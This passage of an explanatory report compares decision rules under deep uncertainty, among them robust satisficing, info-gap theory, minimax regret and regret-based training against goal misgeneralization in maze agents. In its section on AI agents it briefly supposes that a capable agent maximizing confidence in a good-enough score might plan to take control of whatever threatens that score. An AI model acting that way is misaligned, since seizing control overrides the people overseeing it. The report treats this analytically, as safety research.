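Several rules designed for sets of probabilities have a similar defect, because their results can conflict with most of the probabilities in the set or fail to take them into account. One rule permits any act that has the highest expected utility under at least one probability function in the set, so a single outlier is enough to permit an act. The rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatized evaluates each act only by the lowest expected utility that any function in the set gives it. Requiring an act to rank first under every function avoids this defect but will often permit nothing.

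To say "most", however, somebody has to measure how large each part of the committee is. If that measure is itself a probability, it reduces the committee to a single probability distribution, which robust satisficing was supposed to avoid. Suppose a planner gives equal weight to a distribution on which the port has a 10 percent chance of closing and one on which it has a 50 percent chance. Averaging them gives a 30 percent chance, which the planner could use to maximize expected utility. Savage made this argument against probabilities of probabilities.

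Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. A measure is a probability only if it covers a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. On one view of imprecise belief, no member of the committee is correct, because vague evidence calls for a vague opinion, which only the whole committee represents. A measure of the committee's parts would then not be a probability.

They are not sure this reply works. It may appeal to people because they implicitly treat the measure as a probability. Researchers on deep uncertainty also often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct probabilities exist. And the reply doesn't apply when analysts count possible futures, as RAND usually does, because exactly one future will happen. If the 200 water cases are equally likely, reducing the failures from 120 to 25 raises the chance of success from 40 to 87.5 percent. Picking the plan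 with the fewest failures is then the same as maximizing expected utility, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Schwartz and colleagues deny that their norm needs probabilities. In their example, one college has three field biologists and another has one, so the first can lose more of them and still satisfy the student. This comparison needs no probabilities, because any number of departures that would leave the smaller department adequate would leave the larger one adequate too. Likewise, at a threshold of 50, B passes at every closure probability at which A passes and at some where A fails, so B is more robust however anyone weighs the probabilities. But when each of two plans fails in circumstances where the other passes, this kind of comparison can't rank them, and somebody has to decide which failures count for more.

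### Why settle for good enough?

Even if robustness matters, a planner could look for the policy that is best in the widest range of circumstances. The management scientist Martin Starr proposed such a rule, the domain criterion, in the 1960s. Simon's defense of satisficing concerned when to stop searching, but robust satisficing compares plans that are already available, so his defense doesn't explain why the planner should prefer "good enough".

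Mogensen and Thorstad find a better reason in voting theory. Under Starr's rule, each committee member votes for its favorite option, as in a plurality election. Under robust satisficing, each member votes for every option it finds acceptable, as in approval voting. A well-known weakness of plurality elections is that similar options can split the majority's vote. If 60 percent of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies and 40 percent prefer a tax alone, the mix wins. But if the ballot includes two slightly different mixes, the tax may win.

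The same thing can happen to the firm. With equal weight on every closure probability, B is best over 40 percent of the range, A over 35 percent and C over 25 percent, so Starr's rule selects B. Suppose the firm could also choose B2, which keeps a slightly larger reserve and scores 69, 54 and 41 in the three environments. B2 is best over about 28 percent of the range and leaves B with 15 percent, so the rule then selects A, which still has 35 percent. With a threshold of 50, by contrast, B2 passes up to a closure probability of 61 percent, B up to 60 percent and A still only up to 42 percent.

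This matters more for planning than for elections, because a planner can divide any policy into as many variants as they like. The choice between reserves and just-in-time ordering shouldn't depend on how many sizes of reserve the planner lists. Mogensen and Thorstad express this requirement through a condition from the economist Amartya Sen, under which an option that wins from a long list must also win from any shorter version of that list that still contains it.

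Robust satisficing meets Sen's condition if the threshold is a fixed number. Writing 𝒫 for the set of admissible distributions and μ for the measure of its parts, the version they favor chooses the option o that maximizes

$$\mu\left(\{P \in \mathcal{P} : \mathbb{E}_P[U(o)] \ge \tau\}\right)$$

RAND's researchers more often define "good enough" as low regret, and under that definition the condition can fail. If the firm accepts a regret of up to 30, B passes in all three environments, while A and C pass in two each. Adding a reckless policy that scores 105 when suppliers deliver on time and zero otherwise raises B's regret in that environment to 35. B then ties with A and C because of an option that nobody would choose. Lempert and colleagues have defended regret by arguing that decision makers want choices that won't look foolish in retrospect. Mogensen and Thorstad give that desire less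 weight, especially where the aim is to avoid catastrophe, since an unavoidable disaster is still a disaster. The water agency's standard, a fixed percentage above a fixed estimate, is the kind they recommend.

The voting argument shows only that approval voting beats plurality voting. Other voting methods use no threshold, and Mogensen and Thorstad call this the strongest obstacle to their case. Moshe Sniedovich, a critic of info-gap theory, objects in *The satisficing vs optimizing debate* that anyone who cares about robustness can build it into an optimization model. Schwartz and colleagues had answered a version of this objection by arguing that a utility function that rewards robustness still relies on estimates, such as how much returns vary, and that those estimates may be wrong too. They would set a threshold for this function and choose the option that still meets it under the largest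 errors in the estimates. The two approaches have since grown closer in operations research, where *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* uses robust satisficing to find optimal decisions when predictions are uncertain.

### A heuristic for institutions

In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, Thorstad gives these methods a more modest role, as decision procedures rather than criteria of rightness. A criterion of rightness defines which choice is correct, while a decision procedure is a way of reaching a choice. A good procedure need not mention the criterion. For example, someone who believes that the right acts maximize expected utility can still do better by acting out of love for their family than by calculating.

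Thorstad argues that methods for deep uncertainty are heuristics, procedures that simplify a decision. They leave out some relevant information and draw only some of the conclusions that the rest would support. For example, they record whether a plan fails but often not by how much. They also include advice on how to build the model and search for new options, which is normal for a heuristic but would be odd in a definition of correct choice. The methods suit large institutions, which have the resources for the modeling, deliberate in groups and face high stakes. The project to protect London from flooding in the Thames Estuary until 2100 used them alongside standard analysis, because climate models could not reliably predict local conditions so far ahead.

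This reading explains why institutions don't just maximize expected utility. Building a good enough probabilistic model may cost more than they can afford, and a complicated model fitted to sparse data can predict worse than a simple one. Robust satisficing may then produce higher expected utility than trying to maximize it. But expected utility remains the standard on this reading, contrary to the claim of Schwartz and colleagues that robust satisficing replaces it. The case for robust satisficing also comes to depend on its results. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has yet observed the long-run effects of policies chosen this way, and the water study counted failures in a simulation.

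Human policy analysts have a strong case for testing plans against many futures, and they can do so without abandoning expected utility. The case for choosing by a threshold is weaker, and is most convincing when the analysts can defend a fixed standard and one plan meets it in every future where any rival does. Lempert's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) still presents Robust Decision Making mainly as an aid to deliberation among the people involved.

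### What an AI agent would need

None of these works addresses how an AI agent should choose, so applying their arguments to AI agents is an inference. The premise most likely to apply is that missing evidence limits even an agent that calculates perfectly. Simon's argument from limited computing ability weakens as agents become more capable, but the argument of Schwartz and colleagues doesn't, because it rests on missing evidence.

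The other premises are harder to satisfy. The designers of an AI agent would need a list of environments that covers how people and other software respond to it, whereas rainfall in California doesn't respond to the water agency's plan. They would also need a score they understand as well as the agency's managers understood a 20 percent cost overrun, rather than a flawed proxy.

In Robust Decision Making, people also propose the plans, study the failures and decide when to stop. An agent that did all of this itself would still be maximizing its confidence in a good enough outcome, as Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge of any robust satisficer. The water agency did this by comparing seven plans, but a capable agent could search through far more, including plans to take control of whatever might push its score below the threshold.

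## Info-gap decision theory and the dispute over it

Info-gap decision theory measures how far the true environment could be from the planner's best estimate before a policy stops being good enough. Unlike counting the circumstances in which a policy succeeds, this does not require anyone to decide how much weight each circumstance gets. Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the theory, which has been used in engineering, conservation and economics. Its most persistent critic, the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich of the University of Melbourne, argues that it is an old theory under a new name and that it fails under the severe uncertainty it is meant for.

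### Measuring how wrong the estimate can be

The planner needs a best estimate, ẽ, and a family of sets E(α), one for each value of a number α that Ben-Haim calls the horizon of uncertainty. At α = 0 the set contains only the estimate. As α rises, the sets take in more environments and never lose any. The robustness of a policy is the largest horizon at which it still reaches the required score τ everywhere in the set:

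$$\hat\alpha(\pi,\tau) = \max\left\{\alpha \ge 0 : \min_{e \in E(\alpha)} U(\pi,e) \ge \tau\right\}$$

The planner then chooses the policy with the highest robustness. Ben-Haim (2011), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, defines robustness the same way for losses, with an upper limit in place of τ, and assigns zero robustness to any policy that fails even if the estimate is correct. The theory assigns no probabilities to the members of the sets. Ben-Haim (2010), in an FAQ on the theory, denies that this amounts to assuming they are equally likely, since the sets are consistent with infinitely many probability distributions.

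A designer who sets a performance floor decides in advance which environments are plausible, whereas an info-gap planner leaves the size of that set open and finds how large it can get while the results in every environment are still good enough.

In the supplier example, the firm's best estimate might be on-time deliveries (e1), with late deliveries (e2) as a small departure from it and a port closure (e3) as a large one. The sets are then {e1} at a horizon of 0, {e1, e2} at 1 and {e1, e2, e3} at 2.

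| Policy | Worst score at α = 0 | At α = 1 | At α = 2 | Robustness for τ = 60 | Robustness for τ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (orders just in time) | 100 | 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B (modest reserve) | 70 | 55 | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| C (full warehouse) | 50 | 50 | 45 | fails at the estimate | 2 |

A firm that needs 60 should choose A, the only policy that still reaches 60 when deliveries run late. A firm that needs 40 should choose either B or C, which are tied, because A falls short of 40 when the port shuts. At a threshold of 50, all three policies tie with a horizon of 1.

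Ben-Haim considers it a strength that the choice depends on the threshold. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) discusses a planner choosing between a familiar technology and a new one that looks better but is much less certain. If the familiar technology reliably meets the need, the planner should keep it. If it clearly falls short, the planner should switch, even though the new one might fall short too. The planner therefore has to specify what result is necessary before judging which technology is better.

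Demanding more also leaves less room for error. If the firm insists on 100, the best score available at the estimate, only A qualifies and its robustness is zero, so any departure from the estimate means failure. Ben-Haim's main argument against choosing whatever looks best on the current model is that it leaves the planner with no protection against the model's errors, which may be large.

### Is it just maximin?

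In the 2006 edition of his book on the theory, Ben-Haim described info-gap as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, Sniedovich (2007) set out to prove that info-gap is a special case of maximin, the worst-case rule that Wald introduced in the 1940s.

The proof pictures a game against nature. The planner chooses a policy and also a horizon, and nature responds with the worst environment in the set for that horizon. The planner earns α if the policy reaches τ there and nothing if it doesn't:

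$$\max_{\pi,\,\alpha}\ \min_{e \in E(\alpha)}\ \alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[U(\pi,e) \ge \tau\right]$$

With τ at 60, the planner earns 1 by choosing A and a horizon of 1, because A scores at least 60 in both e1 and e2. If the planner chooses A and a horizon of 2, nature picks the port closure and the planner earns nothing. B earns nothing at either horizon. The most the planner can guarantee is therefore 1, with policy A, which is also the info-gap answer. The same construction works for any info-gap problem.

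Ben-Haim replies that the two rules can recommend different policies. If the firm believes that any of the three environments could occur, maximin selects C, which guarantees 45. But if the firm needs 60 to survive, 45 isn't enough, and it does better with A, which lets it survive if the port stays open. He concedes that an observer could always describe the firm's choice as maximin by supposing that it had ruled out a port closure, but the firm itself can't stop believing that a closure is possible just because that would make the worst case acceptable.

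Ben-Haim made a similar comparison in a 2008 paper with Lior Davidovitch. In *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model*, Sniedovich (2008) objects that their maximin model fixed the horizon in advance and left out the required score, though Wald's framework requires neither. He argues that this was too narrow a search to rule out an equivalent maximin model.

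Sniedovich's theorem is correct, and it refutes the claim that info-gap is radically different from earlier theories. But the theorem is about what a planner can write as a maximin problem. In his version nature minimizes the planner's horizon, whereas in the rule Ben-Haim describes nature minimizes the score, and a firm that switched from one to the other would sometimes change its policy. The maximin form is also broad enough to fit any rule that picks the option with the highest number, provided nature has only one move. So the theorem is little help in judging whether info-gap's advice is good.

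It does show that info-gap planners are doing worst-case analysis. Ben-Haim denies this because the sets usually grow without limit, so there is no known worst case overall, but the definition of robustness still uses the worst environment at each horizon. A later paper, *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2010), identifies the model with a much older idea, the "radius of stability", which is the largest disturbance a system can take in any direction before it loses some required property. In practice, the two men disagree less than the tone of the dispute suggests, since Ben-Haim agrees that methods for solving maximin problems often work for info-gap too.

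### Is it only robust near the estimate?

Sniedovich's objection to the estimate is more serious. He proves that a policy's robustness doesn't depend on anything much beyond the horizon where it first fails. Suppose the firm adds a hundred environments farther from e1 than the port closure, and that in each, A scores 0 and B scores 80. With τ at 60, A still has a robustness of 1 and B a robustness of 0, so info-gap still recommends A, even though B now reaches 60 in 101 of the 103 environments and A in only two.

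The recommendation can also change with the estimate. In Sniedovich's example, adapted from Ben-Haim's book, an investor divides a fixed budget between two assets and needs a final value of at least 10 per unit invested. If d is the share in the first asset and the sets are circles around the estimated values ũ₁ and ũ₂, the robustness is

$$\frac{d\,\tilde u_1 + (1-d)\,\tilde u_2 - 10}{\sqrt{d^2 + (1-d)^2}}$$

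For estimates of 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60 percent in the first asset, with a robustness of about 7.2. For estimates of 20 and 20, it is to split the money equally, with a robustness of about 14.1. Sniedovich asks why, under severe uncertainty, anyone should prefer one of these answers to the other.

The problem can be more severe than it is with these numbers. An investor who used the 60 percent split when the estimates should have been 20 and 20 would still have a robustness of 13.9. But Sniedovich also varies the estimates from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, and the recommendation then moves from putting everything in the second asset to putting everything in the first. An investor who put everything in the first asset because of estimates of 20 and 10 would have no robustness if the right estimates were 10 and 20.

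He concludes that info-gap faces a dilemma. If the estimate is good, the uncertainty isn't severe, but if it is poor, success near it is no reason to expect success at the true value.

Ben-Haim replies that the analysis isn't local, because it uses a family of sets that usually expands without limit. This doesn't answer the objection, because the calculation for each policy ends at its first failure however far the sets extend, as in the example with a hundred extra environments.

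Ben-Haim's better answer is that planners don't have to believe the estimate. They start from it, work out how wrong it could be without harm, and then judge whether that is robust enough. This is useful if they have some idea how wrong the estimate might be. A firm that knows ports sometimes shut learns something important when it finds that A fails if the port shuts. But Ben-Haim treats "how robust is robust enough" as a value judgment, when much of it is a factual question about how far the truth might lie from the estimate. If planners could answer that, they could define a plausible set and use a performance floor.

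Ben-Haim also defends the use of models that planners know to be flawed. He argues that no model can fully predict how people and organizations will behave, because they act on what they know, and their behavior will depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. He considers it absurd to wait for a perfect model before acting, and quotes John Locke on the man who starves in his chair because he has no wings to fly. This is a good reason to use an imperfect estimate, but it doesn't justify relying on only one. The investor could repeat the analysis from several starting points, as Sniedovich suggests, and look for a split that does well from most of them.

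In some problems the choice of estimate hardly matters. When the firm was unsure only about the probability of a port closure, for example, B reached an expected score of 50 wherever A did, so B is more robust from any estimate at which A passes. From an estimate of 10 percent, B can tolerate an error of 50 percentage points and A can tolerate 32. From an estimate of 30 percent, B can tolerate 30 and A can tolerate 12. Sniedovich's objection matters when policies fail in different directions, as the two assets do.

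### Does more robustness mean better odds?

Ben-Haim's most ambitious defense is that robustness can serve as a proxy for the probability of success. Under certain conditions, changing a decision to make it more robust never makes success less likely, so a planner can maximize the probability of success without knowing that probability. Ben-Haim proves several theorems to this effect and applies them to investment, monetary policy and animal foraging. An animal has to avoid losing more than a critical amount of energy before its next chance to eat, so natural selection might favor robust foraging.

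He acknowledges that greater robustness doesn't always make success more likely, and cites work by Davidovitch showing that the two are equivalent only under very strict conditions. The equivalence can fail for the firm with a hundred extra environments. At a threshold of 60, A succeeds in e1 and e2, while B succeeds in e1 and the hundred distant environments. A is more robust, but B is more likely to succeed if those hundred environments together are more probable than late deliveries (e2).

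This limits how much the theorems can help under deep uncertainty. Planners need them only when each of two policies succeeds in some environment where the other fails, and any theorem that ranks such policies must assume something about probabilities the planner doesn't know. Evidence that robust strategies are common among animals and investors doesn't solve this problem either. Animals and investors face similar situations repeatedly, and those that bet badly drop out, whereas a policy for a new technology may get only one try.

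Neither side has persuaded the other. Sniedovich (2022), reviewing a 2019 chapter by Ben-Haim, complained that the chapter repeated unsubstantiated claims he had been challenging since 2006. Info-gap is easier to defend as an aid to analysis than as a rule for choosing, and Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, along with RAND's method, as mainly a set of procedures for framing and exploring a decision. A planner can learn from a curve showing how a policy's worst score falls as the error in the estimate grows, whether or not the planner uses that curve to choose a policy.

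### Letting the shortfall grow with distance

Researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, have built a version of robust satisficing that takes distant environments into account. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, let a decision miss its target when the estimate is wrong, but limit how fast the shortfall can grow as the truth moves away from the estimate. In this report's notation, with d(e, ẽ) for the distance between an environment and the estimate, the idea is to choose the policy with the lowest fragility:

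$$\kappa(\pi,\tau) = \min\left\{k \ge 0 : U(\pi,e) \ge \tau - k\,d(e,\tilde e)\ \text{ for every } e\right\}$$

In their models, the estimate is the distribution of past data. They measure its distance from another distribution with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. In tests on an investment portfolio and a production network, their solutions did better on new data than those from the comparison models. They say this reduces the optimizer's curse.

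The firm still needs 60, and the distances are 1 for late deliveries and 2 for a port closure. A falls short by 60 when the port shuts, so its fragility is 30 per unit of distance. B falls short by 5 when deliveries are late and by 20 when the port shuts, so its fragility is 10. C misses 60 at the estimate itself, so the rule excludes it. The firm should therefore choose B, whereas under info-gap it would choose A.

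This answers Sniedovich's objection that info-gap leaves out distant environments. If B scored −1,000 in some environment at a distance of 3, its fragility would rise to about 353 and the firm would go back to A. Fragility also reflects the size of a failure, which info-gap's measure doesn't. But the planner still has to choose the estimate and the measure of distance. If the firm considered a port closure more than 12 times as far from normal as a late delivery, A would be less fragile than B.

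The two approaches are the extremes of one family of rules. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which studies an algorithm that learns which actions work while an adversary disturbs them, replaces the permitted shortfall kd with (kd)^p. At p = 1, the shortfall can grow in proportion to distance. As p rises, the rule allows less shortfall close to the estimate and more farther away, until in the limit it guarantees τ up to some distance and nothing beyond, just as info-gap does. The firm that needs 60 would choose B for values of p below about 3.6 and A above that. A designer can therefore decide how much distant failures should matter, but may have little evidence for that decision.

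### A test in reinforcement learning

*Robust Satisficing MDPs* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which each action leads to the next state with certain probabilities. The agent has to estimate these probabilities, often from limited data. The method requires the policy to reach the target return if the estimates are right. If they are wrong, the model's figures for how often the agent visits each state become inconsistent with one another, and the method minimizes how fast this inconsistency can grow as the true probabilities move away from the estimates. It therefore controls the loss of return only indirectly.

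One test used "river swim", a small problem in which an agent moves left or right among ten states with different rewards. The researchers gave each method the true transition probabilities, recorded the return it predicted, and then tested its policy on 1,000 altered versions of the river. They compared robust satisficing with a worst-case method that maximizes the lowest return across all transition probabilities within a given radius of the estimate. The last column below is the predicted return plus the median difference they report.

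| Method | Predicted return | Median return after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximization | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust satisficing, target 90% of the maximum | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Robust satisficing, target 80% | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Worst-case method, radius 0.3 | 38.6 | 54.2 |
| Worst-case method, radius 1.5 | 11.3 | 54.3 |

With a target of 90 percent of the maximum, robust satisficing met its prediction in at least half of the altered rivers, and its prediction was much closer to the typical result than the worst-case method's predictions were. Ruan and colleagues count this as a success, and such a prediction would help a designer who wants to know what to expect. But the methods' policies earned almost the same median return, and ordinary maximization did as well as any of them. In a separate test with policies learned from limited data, robust satisficing did better in most cases, both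 on average and in the worst tenth of runs, so it may help more when the agent's estimates are poor.

The worst-case method guarantees its prediction of 38.6 for every set of transition probabilities within its radius, as a performance floor would. The agent has to meet the target of 52.7 only under the estimated probabilities, and may miss it under any others. A designer may prefer the higher target if occasional small misses are tolerable, but otherwise needs the guarantee.

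More recent work has moved from average results toward individual ones. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) limits how far a decision's actual outcome can miss its target, in proportion to how far events depart from a prediction. This better suits a designer who cannot accept a single bad run, though the guarantee weakens as the prediction gets worse.

All these methods keep the single estimate that Sniedovich objects to, but they are easier to defend than info-gap applied under severe uncertainty because they usually start from data. A company with years of sales records can check how wrong its past forecasts were and judge whether the estimate is good enough to center the analysis on. The designers of an AI agent that will work in unfamiliar conditions have no such record for those conditions, and they learn little from low fragility around the training environment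 if the agent ends up in a very different one.

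## The case for minimax regret

Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. It needs neither a prior nor a best estimate of the environment. Savage proposed the rule in 1951, three years before he published his axioms for expected utility. AI researchers have since turned it into a training method, and in small experiments it has stopped agents from learning the wrong goal.

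### What regret fixes in worst-case planning

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) describes someone who is about to use a ladder and realizes it may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another brings a loss of 1. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and a loss of 10 if it isn't. Suppose this person can also run a free test that is right 90 percent of the time, and act on the result.

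| Plan | Ladder defective | Ladder sound | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw it away | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Use it | −10 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| Follow the test | −1.9 | 0.8 | −1.9 | 0.9 |

Maximin recommends throwing the ladder away, and would do so even if the test were right 99.9 percent of the time, because any chance of error makes the worst score slightly lower than −1. Savage finds this absurd. Minimax regret recommends following the test, and would do so as long as the test were wrong less than 22 percent of the time. Nobody can do better than −1 with a defective ladder, so that loss adds nothing to any plan's regret.

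Doctors face the same problem when they choose between treatments. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, notes that a maximin planner ignores clinical trial data. In common trial designs, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the better average result. Manski also prefers minimax regret to the convention of adopting a new treatment only after a statistically significant result. That convention allows a 5 percent chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment but a 10 to 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, and ignores how much patients lose from either mistake.

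Minimax regret still ignores how likely each environment is. In the 1950s, Savage imagined being offered an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet and losing brings the same regret as declining it and missing a win, so minimizing the maximum regret means flipping a coin, even though most people would have gladly bet against obsolescence.

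The rule can also give up a lot in most environments for a slight gain in the worst one. Savage discusses estimating a coin's chance of landing heads. With 10,000 tosses, the usual estimate is the observed share of heads, and the minimax-regret estimate is slightly closer to one half. The largest expected squared error is 2 percent lower with the minimax-regret estimate than with the usual one. But if the true chance of heads is 90 percent, the minimax-regret estimate's expected squared error is 2.7 times as large.

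Savage therefore defended minimax regret only as a rule of thumb for cases where the largest regret can be made small. In those cases, someone who follows it can't lose much compared with any other plan, which supporters of a rival plan often can't promise. In a new preface in 1971, he called minimax rules ill-founded.

### A new option can change the choice

In the supplier example, minimax regret selected B, which keeps a modest reserve. Suppose the firm also considers policy D, which prepares only for a port closure and scores 0, 0 and 100.

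| Policy | e1 | e2 | e3 | Largest regret without D | Largest regret with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (orders just in time) | 100 | 60 | 0 | 45 | 100 |
| B (modest reserve) | 70 | 55 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| C (full warehouse) | 50 | 50 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| D (bets on a closure) | 0 | 0 | 100 | | 100 |

No rule selects D, which has an expected score of 10, a worst score of 0 and a largest regret of 100. Expected utility still selects A and maximin still selects C, but minimax regret now selects C instead of B. The choice changes because D raises the best available score in e3 from 45 to 100, which increases the regret there from 5 to 60 for B and from 0 to 55 for C.

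The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. He thought an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others, a condition decision theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Savage compares the effect to a customer who orders duck instead of chicken on learning that the butcher has geese. Anderson and Zachary find that such failures are very widespread under minimax regret. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision rules, treats the objection as a convincing reason to reject minimax regret. It favors a criterion by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes.

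Relative floors have the same weakness. The smallest shortfall limit that at least one policy can meet rises from 30 to 55, although B hasn't become any worse. An employee who wanted a full warehouse could get one by proposing D.

### Is the new option irrelevant?

A new option can change the regrets only if it beats every existing option in some environment. If D scored 44 when the port shuts, adding it would leave the other options' regrets unchanged. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes a condition of this kind among its axioms for minimax regret. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that the condition rules out the decoy effect, in which shoppers become more likely to buy a product when a clearly inferior version is on sale beside it.

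One could also argue that D is relevant. For Manski, the largest regret measures the most a planner can lose by not knowing the true environment. With D available, a firm that knew the port would shut could earn 100, so the potential loss from not knowing is larger. This is a good reply if that loss matters, but it is weaker if the firm cares only about its earnings, because B and C earn the same whether or not D exists.

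Manski adds that breaking an axiom matters only if it leads to worse results. When minimax regret selects a single option, that option is never dominated, and neither B nor C is dominated here. Manski also cites Sen, who argued in 1993 that conforming to such axioms isn't in itself a sound test of a decision rule. Mogensen and Thorstad had used Sen's own condition to argue against defining "good enough" by regret.

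Savage also considers a group that has to agree on one option. For example, three managers might each be certain of a different environment and want a compromise that gives nobody too much to complain about. Before D appears, the manager who expects a port closure gives up only 5 points by accepting B. Once D is available, accepting B means giving up 60, so the group has a reason to move toward C. Savage remarks that a banquet committee about to choose chicken might similarly compromise on duck once somebody mentions goose.

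Savage also did not think the rule identified the best option. A rule that never reversed itself in this way would have to rank all options consistently, and if it also obeyed the sure-thing principle, it would rely on probabilities again. Similarly, the version of minimax regret in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* avoids the kind of changes of plan that Al-Najjar and Weinstein found in worst-case preferences, but it requires the agent to act as if it had one probability distribution over the data it might see.

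In AI training, the regret comparison usually covers every policy the agent could follow, so nobody can manipulate the choice by adding another. But the best achievable score is rarely known, so the training software may have to compare the agent with the best performance it has recorded so far.

### How an agent learns the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use minimax regret to counter goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. In their example, a mouse earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse could learn to look for the cheese or to go to the corner, and either would earn almost the same reward. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after training, a mouse that learned to go to the corner will still run there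 skillfully but will usually find no cheese.

This differs from reward hacking because the reward is correct. Nobody rewards the mouse for reaching the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call "go to the corner" a proxy goal because it leads to the same behavior as the true goal in most training situations.

They call each maze a level, which is one environment. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. With Ũ for the score under the proxy goal and U for the true score, this means

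$$\arg\max_{\pi} \tilde U(\pi,e) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} U(\pi,e)$$

A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than an amount c below the best true score. Most mazes with cheese outside the corner are distinguishing. A maze with cheese in the corner is not, so training there can't teach the mouse that the corner is the wrong goal. The danger arises when distinguishing levels are rare in training but common afterward.

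### What the two theorems prove

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, where the objective is to maximize the average score. Scores run from 0 to 1, and because no training is perfect, the theorem allows any policy whose average is within ε of the best. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere can qualify. It loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 point in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most ε.

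For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze out of 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. If 90 percent of the mazes after training are distinguishing, and the mouse loses more than 0.8 in each of them by going to the corner, its average loss is more than 0.72. The theorem shows that ordinary training could produce this policy, but not that it will.

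The second theorem concerns a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible. In this setting, the smallest possible is zero. The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can take the best route in each one. The policy's regret is therefore at most ε in every level, and its average shortfall can't exceed its largest:

$$\text{average shortfall after training} \;\le\; \max_{e \in E}\left[\max_{\pi'} U(\pi',e) - U(\pi,e)\right] \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

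This holds for any mix of levels and is the same as meeting a relative floor with a permitted shortfall of ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best under every possible mix must meet that floor.

The second proof is short because its assumption is strong. If training were perfect, maximizing the average would work too, provided that every level appeared in training at least occasionally. When training is imperfect, the average error can be small despite complete failure in a few rare levels, whereas a small maximum regret rules out such failures. The theorem doesn't address whether real training can make the maximum regret small.

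Both theorems assume that the agent can tell which level it is in. The guarantee is weaker when it can't. The firm choosing among A, B and C doesn't know what its suppliers will do, so the lowest maximum regret it can achieve is 30, by choosing B. If suppliers always deliver on time, B earns 30 points less than A would have. The bound that Abdel Sadek and colleagues derive for such cases allows for this gap. They suggest that a refinement by Beukman and colleagues, which applies further criteria once the maximum regret is minimized, could help.

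The method also requires that designers can train the agent in the rare levels, though they don't have to know in advance which levels those are or what the proxy goal is. The guarantee doesn't cover levels outside the training space. Above all, the reward has to be right in the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers are most likely to specify a reward badly in unusual cases, and they leave uncertainty about the reward to future work.

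### An adversary that looks for regret

Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed distribution. In regret-based training, such as the method of Dennis and colleagues, an adversary chooses them instead. If the mouse always runs to the corner, mazes with cheese elsewhere have high regret, so the adversary chooses more of them. As the mouse learns to find the cheese there, the regret falls and the adversary moves on to other mazes.

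Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two adversaries. The first, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a collection of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest regret. In other rounds the agent trains on levels from the collection, and the adversary updates its estimates. The second, ACCEL, does the same but also makes small random changes to levels the agent has just played and keeps any altered versions with high regret. In the main experiments, these changes could move a wall or the mouse's starting point but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

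To calculate regret, each adversary needs the best score achievable in a level. The researchers tried two ways of finding it. One takes the highest score the agent has ever achieved in that level. The other calculates the exact maximum, for example by finding the shortest route to the cheese. Exact calculation is possible in a small maze but seldom in practical tasks.

### What happened in the mazes

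The experiments used three tasks on a 13-by-13 grid. The last column gives the approximate share of rare levels that ordinary training needed to produce the intended goal.

| Task | Usual training levels | Rare levels | Wrong goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | Reach the dish | 1% |
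| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect too many keys | 10% |

The researchers varied this share from 10⁻⁵ (one level in 100,000) to 10⁻¹ and tested each trained agent on 256 rare levels. Agents that failed on these levels had still learned useful skills. They did well in ordinary levels, and in the rare ones they reliably reached the corner or the dish, or picked up more keys than they could use.

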